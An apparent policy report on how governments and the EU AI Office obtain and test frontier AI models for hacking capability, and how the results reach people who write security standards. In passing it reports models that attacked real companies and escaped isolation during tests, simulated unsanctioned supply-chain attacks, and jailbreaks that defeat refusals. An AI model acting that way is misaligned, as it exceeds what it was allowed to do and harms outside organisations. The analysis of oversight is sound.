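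*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as objecting that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A company cannot sensibly decide whether to volunteer for a process it has not seen. Semafor reports that people in the industry expected some firms to stay out for this reason. Secrecy could therefore reduce the number of models the government can test.

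Smaller developers also fear that voluntary testing favours their largest competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, though Forlini reports that several smaller ones were there. The largest developers also bear most of the burden, since a company whose models are well behind the frontier would have nothing to submit. Large firms could gain an advantage later if customers start to treat government review as a mark of quality that open-weight and smaller developers cannot get.

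### Is it really voluntary?

The administration says developers may choose whether to take part. The June order supports this claim because it sets no penalty for developers that decline. When the administration presented a second set of voluntary commitments in September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

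Critics with different politics argue that the system is a licensing regime in practice. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes that the steps add up to one, though no single step created it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market institute, told Semafor that the government was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same argument by 26 June, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6.

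Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main concern is that an administration could abuse its power without anyone outside knowing. It could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but Congress and the courts would find it hard to detect under the present arrangements.

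The critics are largely right that developers are under pressure to agree to testing. Developers have seen the government take Anthropic's models offline, so they know that refusing a request could have serious consequences. OpenAI's 13-day delay and the September request that developers let the US government test models before Britain did both suggest that requests put pressure on developers even without a legal order. How much pressure is uncertain, because no American developer is publicly known to have refused a request and released a comparable closed model anyway.

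"Licensing" is a slightly misleading word for voluntary testing, because a licence usually has published conditions and protects its holder once granted. Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5 before launch, but the government ordered the model offline three days after release. Taking part in testing had not given the company a clear standard to meet or protection afterwards.

The pressure on developers may also help standard-writers inside the government by making companies more likely to hand over their models, but it gives the government no right to any particular test. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A CISA official who needed to know how fast a model could exploit server software might be unable to require an answer.

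Some supporters of the order became uneasy about its effects. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent benchmark, and Sacks wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race". If foreign models keep catching up, American developers will have a stronger argument for ignoring requests that their foreign competitors do not receive.

### The NSA's two jobs

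The order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The agency has the expertise to judge a model's hacking skills, probably more than any civilian agency, and it had used Mythos Preview since April. But it also has its own interests in the decision, because it defends American government networks and breaks into foreign ones.

A low threshold would make more models eligible for review and could give the government a month with each one before any partner gets access. In that time the NSA could learn how to use a model for spying, or find flaws in foreign systems before anyone fixed them. Under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, national security agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own professionals. The NSA also has a consulting role in the clearinghouse, which handles unfixed flaws, and the order does not specify whether the agency may use the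 flaws it sees there.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has chosen a good threshold, because the threshold is classified. They also could not judge the agency's advice on DES or Dual_EC_DRBG when they received it.

The duty to consult CISA and the national cyber director offers some protection, but under the order neither can overrule the NSA's director. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". A smaller change would be to let CAISI measure each model and publish a summary, with the NSA adding any classified evidence it has. CAISI would need a permanent leader and permission to publish.

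### The September accord and the auditors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

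The accord set no dates, but a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

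The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, in which models under test attacked real companies. An auditor could check whether a developer isolates its tests properly and notices when a model escapes. The findings would help someone write standards for developers, but they would not show a defender how quickly to install updates.

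The auditors also have no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the pledges remain voluntary. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors. The published commitments include a review by board members but no public report, so an agency outside the arrangement may never see the auditors' findings.

The task force may produce something more useful for people writing standards. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report will cover cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. If the task force keeps to schedule, it will finish in mid-February, a little over two months after CISA's patching deadlines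 take effect.

At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". NIST, which writes encryption standards, can probably ask colleagues for the analysis behind this assessment. A standards body abroad would have to trust the assessment or repeat the analysis.

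## Can the law compel access?

An American developer that refuses to give CAISI or the White House access to a model breaks no law. In the European Union, refusing to hand over a powerful model for testing can cost a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's AI Office has had this power since 2 August 2026. It is much less clear whether the power covers a model that only a few partners in another country can use, as was the case with Mythos Preview in April.

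### Which models the EU law covers

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides it is equivalent to one that does. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

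A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to how well the model can hack.

A developer can contest the classification, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that the model's safeguards make it harmless. This matters for hacking because a model that refuses to write exploits may write them after a jailbreak.

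Developers can estimate how much computing a model's training will take before it starts. Under the guidelines, they are therefore expected to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, possibly months before it is finished. The AI Office should then know about a frontier model long before most cyber agencies do. But the notification mainly has to include the estimate and explain how the developer made it, so the office may learn nothing about what the model can do.

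*Article 55* requires the developer to test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

### From a question to the model

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "a first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The Commission can then demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to its text of *Article 91*.

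The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself if the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, may prompt an investigation, but the text does not require an alert.

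In July the European Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code or the servers it runs on, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the test, and it must stop logging what the testers do if the Commission asks.

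These rules would let officials run a model with its safeguards off, which someone setting a patch deadline needs to do. They go further than any publicly known guarantee in the American agreements.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, refusing access carries a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CMS correctly gives the 3% figure, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1%. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

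The EU amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus package, but the Commission's updated text shows no changes to Articles 51, 91 or 92.

### The Code of Practice

Most leading Western developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta is the main exception, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. Companies that do not sign must show this another way, and under the guidelines they can expect more requests for information and access.

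The code names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This includes the risk that a model makes attacks easier or more damaging, for example by finding flaws or writing exploits automatically.

Signatories also write a model report for the AI Office, normally by the time they put the model on the market. It covers the tests they ran, the safeguards they chose and why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. The report could be very useful to someone writing standards for developers. But the developer writes it itself, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed how much difference a few omitted examples can make.

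The code partly addresses this by requiring independent outside evaluators. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could apply often, because there are few such evaluators. The European Commission has held a workshop on what qualifications to require. It warns in its guidelines that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, so two evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

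### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also received requests, after their models broke into outside organisations during tests over the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the two grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, so these requests could be a step towards testing the models. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet demanded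 access to a model.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by agreement. LaCasse reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that once the powers took effect, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect. The threat of compulsion may have helped, but the two sides had been negotiating since the spring, and the Commission has not said what led to the agreement.

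Regnier was blunter on 11 September, telling reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### Would the law have reached Mythos?

Suppose the powers had been in force in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The guidelines define placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

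Giving the model to an American company for use in the United States probably would not count, but giving it to a bank in Frankfurt probably would, even for free. Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June, and one member in the EU might have been enough. Where a company is headquartered may not settle the question, because partners such as Amazon also have engineers and data centres in Europe.

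A developer's internal use of a model might also count as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover models used in internal processes that are essential for serving customers. If a company used a restricted model to secure the software behind a chatbot it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the restricted model was on the market too. That argument would stretch the law, and the company would have good reason to challenge it in court.

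CMS found the law unclear on a model that is blocked in Europe but used to attack computers there. It thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The Commission would have a better case for demanding access to Mythos 5. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run (the main stage of training) counts as the same model. If Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that Mythos 5 is already on the market too and demand to test it without Fable's restrictions. This argument would not have worked in April for Mythos Preview, which had no public version.

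It is also uncertain whether the AI Office can demand a model before its release. The guidelines mention access requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which they count from the start of pre-training. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers have also raised the research exemption over the summer's incidents, because the models were still being tested.

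The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. For an entirely new model with no customers, the developer seems to have the stronger argument. Standard-writers who rely on Article 92 would therefore probably get a model around the time of its release or later, rather than months before. That is still much earlier than an open-weight equivalent would be available.

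The rules may also discourage developers from sharing models. If giving one European hospital early access triggers all the duties of the Act, the easiest course for a developer is to give European hospitals no early access. Even lending a model to ENISA might count as placing it on the market. The Commission could solve this problem by stating that supplying a model to a public agency for defensive testing does not trigger the duties.

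### Can 36 people do it?

The figure of 36 comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* and covers only the unit that uses the enforcement powers. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office as a whole had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

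That is enough people to test one model well, especially with ENISA's help. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but designing them can take months, as it did for AISI's Zero Energy range. The AI Office also has to write legally sound decisions and defend them against companies with large legal teams.

The office probably could not test every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between them in September alone. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has also given the office more to do, including supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

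The Commission can hire outside experts, but under its rules it must consider any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it also counts against some of the people who know the models best, because developers have paid them to test earlier versions. The Commission also has cheaper sources of information. It has opened a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

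### What if another government forbids the transfer?

If the AI Office had been able to demand access to Mythos 5 during the American export ban in June, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law. Sending European officials to test the model at the company's offices in San Francisco would not have helped, because the ban applied to foreign nationals there too.

Article 92 does not address this conflict. The Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent violations, and Anthropic could argue that obeying its own government was neither. The Commission could reply that refusing access was deliberate. It could also order the company to withdraw the model from the European market, but that would not produce any test results.

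An American expert working in the United States might be able to run the tests for the Commission, though the US government could restrict what the expert sent back. In practice, the EU would need an agreement with that government, because the EU's legal power over the developer does not extend to it. An agreement may be hard to get, since the US increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to The Next Web.

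### Britain, California and New York

Britain has a strong testing body but no legal power to demand models, the reverse of the EU. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan in that year's King's Speech. No such rules were in force by November 2026. A British law could be short, since AISI already has the staff and the tests. It would mainly need to give the institute a right to access each new model some weeks before release. That right would have strengthened AISI's position in September, though it could not have overridden an American ban.

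California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report to officials but doesn't require them to provide access to their models. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries can cover models that nobody outside the company has, so California may learn about some risks before a model is released, while the EU learns about them only afterwards.

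The California law is weaker on ordinary hacking. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Helping a criminal write an exploit may fall outside that definition, even though such help is the main concern for anyone setting a patch deadline. CMS notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit releasing a model that poses catastrophic risks.

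New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Can officials demand the model? | What developers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, at least once it is on the market | Training computation, serious incidents and, for signatories of the code, a model report | Enforceable since August 2026 |
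| UK | No | Nothing specific to frontier models | Promised in 2024, not in force by November 2026 |
| California | No | Safety plans, summaries of risks from internal use, serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | No | Safety plans, serious incidents | Due in January 2027 |
| US federal government | No | Nothing under the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing | Voluntary |

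### What legislators have received

Legislators have mostly learned about these models from officials, who sometimes had no access either. At the European Parliament's hearing on 6 May, which Anthropic did not attend, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told members that "in our analysis of the model", it showed significant capabilities. Her office had no access to Mythos Preview at the time, so the analysis must have relied on published results or on what Anthropic had said. Members could question her about the conclusions, but nobody in the room could describe tests that Anthropic had not published.

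Members can also put written questions to the Commission. The AI Office's staffing figures became public because Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked for them. Those figures help Parliament decide whether to give the office more money, a decision only legislators and governments can make.

CISA has told the US Congress about its own shortage of resources, and the Congressional Research Service has given Congress a public analysis of voluntary testing. A short written summary from the testers might have prevented Senator Mark Warner's reported misunderstanding of the NSA's work with Mythos.

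Legislators do not need to use the model. Spending an afternoon with Mythos 5 would teach a senator little about how quickly hospitals should install updates. Legislators decide who must follow a rule, which agency sets its numerical requirements and how to check compliance. For this, they need to know roughly how fast the evidence is changing. If an agency told them that models had only recently become able to turn patches into exploits within hours, they could see why a deadline fixed in a statute might soon be out of date.

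The EU's computing threshold is a reasonable example of delegation. Legislators wrote 10^25 into the Act but told the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes. Parliament or the member states' governments can block an update within three months, or revoke the Commission's power to make updates. They can therefore control the threshold without choosing each new number, but only if they can tell a good update from a bad one.

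Legislators need regular results on the same tests, and advisers who work for neither the developer nor the agency. Congress had such advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995. Secret briefings are a poor replacement because members cannot show the material to outside experts or cite it to explain their votes. An agency that briefs legislators in secret should also give them a version they can quote.

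### Objections to compulsion

Developers and their supporters worry that mandatory testing will delay useful models. Article 92 does not require developers to wait for a test before releasing a model, although the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases where it appears to break the law. Voluntary systems also cause delays, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6. A stronger objection is that legal procedures are slow for the regulator. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and a court case could last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

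Leaks are a more serious risk, since an AI Office that held model weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The power to switch off a developer's logging adds to the risk, because those logs could reveal a thief or a dishonest tester. But officials can usually measure a model's hacking ability on the developer's own servers, without a copy of the weights, and keep their own secure logs. The July rules support this approach by requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

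A developer could also respond by leaving the European market. The developer of a popular chatbot is unlikely to do so, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have many European customers. But if a model is restricted to a few dozen partners, as Mythos Preview is, the developer would lose little by excluding Europe. The threat of withdrawal is therefore most credible for the models that standard-writers most want to test. Withdrawal would also leave European companies without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, which would remain exposed to any attacker who obtained a similar model.

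Compulsion could also damage voluntary cooperation. A company that shares a model willingly may lend its engineers, explain surprising results and suggest better tests, while one acting under a legal order may do only what the order requires. AISI has gained a lot from the help of willing companies, but its experience in September showed that voluntary cooperation can fail at short notice. The AI Office's approach of talking first and keeping its legal powers in reserve is a sensible compromise, as long as developers believe it would use them.

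## How could test results reach the people who write standards?

Even if the EU's AI Office gets every model it asks for, only a few dozen officials in Brussels will be able to test them. The people who write security rules for hospitals in Portugal or water utilities in Ohio will probably never run a frontier model before its release. Their knowledge will depend on what a testing body passes on to them, and how quickly.

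Five arrangements could bring them that information. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | What the standard-writer gets | Who gets it | How soon | Problem it would solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in several versions | Success rates, times and costs, with more detail for vetted readers | Everyone, or vetted agencies | Days to weeks after a test | Results stay inside the testing body |
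| Standards staff in testing bodies | A say in what to test, and the raw results | The agency that sends them | During the test | Tests measure the wrong thing |
| Joint tests, or an ally's results | The figures the ally has | Partner governments | Weeks, if the ally agrees | A country has no access or no testers |
| Independent auditors | Findings about a developer's safeguards and monitoring | A regulator | Months, or sooner if auditors work inside the company | Developers choose what to report |
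| Capability triggers | Notice that a model has passed a stated level | Everyone the standard covers | As soon as the tester certifies the result | Rules go out of date |

### One test, several reports

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the country's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that testers share information openly by default and distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can get more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Testers should withhold attack techniques and dangerous data. They should also withhold many test questions, because developers could train later models on them.

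People who write standards rarely need the dangerous parts of a test result. Suppose a tester finds that a model takes a median of nine hours to turn a patch for server software into an exploit. That figure would help an agency set a deadline for installing patches without helping anyone attack a server. The public report could include it, along with the number of attempts, the budget, the version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. A restricted report for cyber agencies could break the figure down by type of software and describe which defences slowed the model. Only the exploits and the unfixed flaws would need to be classified.

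Cyber agencies already label documents to show who may read them. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a bulletin marked "red" is for named recipients only, and anyone may read one marked "clear". *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a warning from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), was marked "clear". A testing body could use the same labels for its results.

Public reports can come out quickly. AISI finished its pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results 18 days later. Some useful findings are also short. In September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers it relies on. Someone writing rules for developers can use this finding without learning how the attacks work.

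A testing body can also stop publishing, as CAISI mostly has. One remedy is to require reporting by law and have another agency pass the results on. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, proposed that Congress require developers of advanced models to report their test results on dangerous capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would sort and distribute the reports. This would help American agencies most. An agency whose main job is policing exports might be slow to send results abroad.

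### Standards staff inside the testing body

A report covers only what the testers chose to test. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has got in, so even a full report on them would not show CISA how long a patch deadline should be. A CISA official who spent six months at a testing body could ask for a test of the time to exploit while the testers were still planning their work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, that testers should first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

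There are partial precedents. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* promised exchanges and secondments (temporary postings) between the two countries, but for research and testing rather than writing standards. In the United States, CAISI's taskforce lets staff from other agencies join its evaluations. The closest working example is probably in the UK, where AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, which writes the country's cyber advice.

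Small agencies can't easily spare an expert for a six-month secondment. Secondments also don't solve the problem of secrecy, because an official who learns a figure under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to cite it when a company asks why its deadline is three days. Secondments therefore work best alongside a report that the agency can quote.

### Joint tests and an ally's results

Countries that cannot get a model could test it jointly with other countries or use those countries' results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024, links testing bodies in nine countries and the EU. It ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that the February exercise tested how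 well models follow safety rules in different languages.

The July exercise included hacking tests. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office ran them with two other members, Britain and Australia. The three gave two open models ten attempts at each task in two public benchmarks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied the settings.

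AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that bugs in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. It also reports that doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but the participants warned that more capable models might need higher limits. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

People who write standards could learn little about the threat from this, because the exercise was mainly about methods, the organisers did not name the models, and tests of open models give no early warning. But common methods make it safer to use another country's figures. Earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", so an agency that accepts an ally's score needs to know how the ally got it.

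The network has been slower to agree on sharing results. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from early 2026, still lists what to share as an open question. The members' first guidance document, completed later that year, is also about how to test. The United States is a member but does not appear among the participants in either 2025 exercise. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

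Two countries can agree more easily than ten. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3, and NIST published the assessment on 23 July, so any government could read it. However, that model involved no American developer's secrets.

Test results are harder to share with allies before a model is released. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorted information by the risk of sharing it with the whole network. Thurnherr considered test standards, definitions of incidents and testing software safe to share by default, and results from pre-release tests a grey area after the model's release. Before release, Thurnherr would not share those results with the network by default, though a testing body might still give them to a trusted ally. A leak could help a rival developer or government, and the company might respond by refusing to hand over its next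 model.

That last argument is strongest where testing is voluntary. Thurnherr expected cooperation with companies to matter less if testing bodies gained the power to compel them. The AI Office now has that power, at least for models on the EU market, so it could share somewhat more than AISI.

### Auditors who report to a regulator

Test results reveal little about how a developer protects its model from theft or notices when the model misbehaves. An auditor can examine both from inside the company, but the published commitments in the White House accord do not require the companies' auditors to report to a regulator.

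California is trying to build a more formal system (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the developers of the most powerful models. An evaluator inside a company could warn a regulator months before a model's release, if the terms of the job allow it.

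The hard part is keeping evaluators independent of the companies they check. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of testing organisations, sets out basic rules. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, give it other significant business, or pay it according to what it finds. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and several should work at each company and be free to say where they disagree.

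These rules would still allow a developer to pick its evaluators and pay them a flat fee, and they don't cover less direct ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the forum's twelve members share board members and charitable funders, and that the head of one used to advise OpenAI. Testers may have gained the necessary skill by working at a developer, so a ban on such ties would exclude many of the best people. Requiring disclosure is more realistic.

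The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers and assign a firm to each audit. Because developers would not choose their auditors, an auditor could report bad news without fear of losing the client. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out unless Congress or large customers insisted on one.

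The Federation of American Scientists makes its most direct proposals for Executive Order 14409 in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

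This would probably catch technical errors in the benchmark. It would do less to guard against the NSA's own interests, because the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, would appoint the assessors and already has contracts with them. The results would also stay classified, so a standard-writer in Canada would learn nothing new.

The paper's other recommendation, which could help outsiders more, is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. If writing security standards for hospitals or power companies counted as a qualifying function, a state regulator could apply for early access under those criteria. The paper focuses on companies that run critical infrastructure, so including standard-writers would extend its recommendation.

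### Has a test result ever changed a rule?

In the clearest case so far, the NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy results on 1 December by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI describes this as its normal route to the public, in which it tracks how fast models improve and bodies such as the NCSC turn the findings into advice.

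That case changed non-binding advice. No agency is publicly known to have shortened a mandatory deadline because of a particular test. There are more examples of tests leading organisations to change their safeguards. AISI, for example, tightened its controls on internet access after its own test agents acted against real people. An organisation's managers can decide to change its safeguards themselves, while changing a binding rule can take months of consultation.

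### A standard with a trigger

An agency could save some of that time by deciding in advance what evidence would make it act. The following example is invented, but it uses real test results.

Suppose a standard requires British hospitals to check serious security alerts within 24 hours. It also requires the NCSC to review that rule if any model, with its safeguards off, takes over Zero Energy in at least five of ten runs and has a median time under 24 hours. At that speed, an intruder could often finish before the hospital checked the alert. AISI runs the test and certifies the result. The NCSC then has 60 days to keep or change the rule, and hospitals have 90 days to comply with any change.

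The trigger concerns alerts and not patches, because AISI's ranges start after a break-in.

| Model | Runs completed | Median time | Would it trigger a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | Yes |

If AISI had certified the result when it published on 1 December, the review would end by 30 January 2027 and a new rule would apply from 30 April. If open-weight models lag by five to seven months, counting from AISI's tests in mid-November, criminals could download a comparable model between mid-April and mid-June. The rule would arrive roughly in time, but if hospitals had 180 days to comply, as federal agencies did under CISA's directive, it would not apply until late July.

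The trigger only starts a review, because a test range lacks many of a real hospital's defenses and a good score there might not justify new duties. Changing the rule automatically would be faster, but each mistake would cost hospitals money.

A model could set off the trigger by luck. With a true success rate of 30%, it would have a 15% chance of completing at least five of ten independent runs. If AISI tested ten such models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 80%. Requiring a second set of ten runs with the same pass mark would cut that to about 20%. A model with a true success rate of 70% would still pass both sets about 91% of the time.

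Saturation is harder to fix, because once every new model completes the range, the trigger can't detect further advances. Zero Energy may already be close to that point. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that AI beat it in the first round. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry. The security company Armadin said its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

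Time and cost remain useful measures for longer than success rates. Both Astra models solved the range in every finished run, but the newer one needed well under half the time and money. The standard could therefore set its next trigger at a median time of six hours while AISI builds a harder range. Naming the harder range before models solve the old one would be better.

A faulty test can also fail to set off the trigger when it should, so AISI should check that every step of the range is possible before certifying that a model failed.

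Developers and others will dispute some results. A company might argue that its public model refuses to attack anything, or that AISI tested a version nobody will sell. AISI found with Mythos Preview that the version matters. If the trigger had been five completed runs in ten on The Last Ones, the early version would have missed it, and a later version of the same product would have met it within weeks.

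The standard should settle these arguments in advance. It could specify that the version that counts is the strongest one AISI has tested, give the developer 14 days to object, and have a second testing body repeat the runs. The 60 days should keep running during this process, because a long dispute could leave hospitals with an outdated rule when criminals get the model, whereas an unnecessary review wastes some weeks of staff time.

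A trigger based on test results can't work if the testers don't have the model. AISI had no early version of Mythos 5.1 in September, so a standard that relied only on this trigger could have stayed unchanged however capable that model was. The standard therefore also needs a fixed annual review. AISI should also run the same test on each leading open-weight model, since nobody can withhold those.

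### What sharing costs

Each additional user makes a leak more likely. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few members of a private Discord group gained access to it. One member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). The group used the model regularly for about two weeks, until Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the group had not used the model for hacking, and the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

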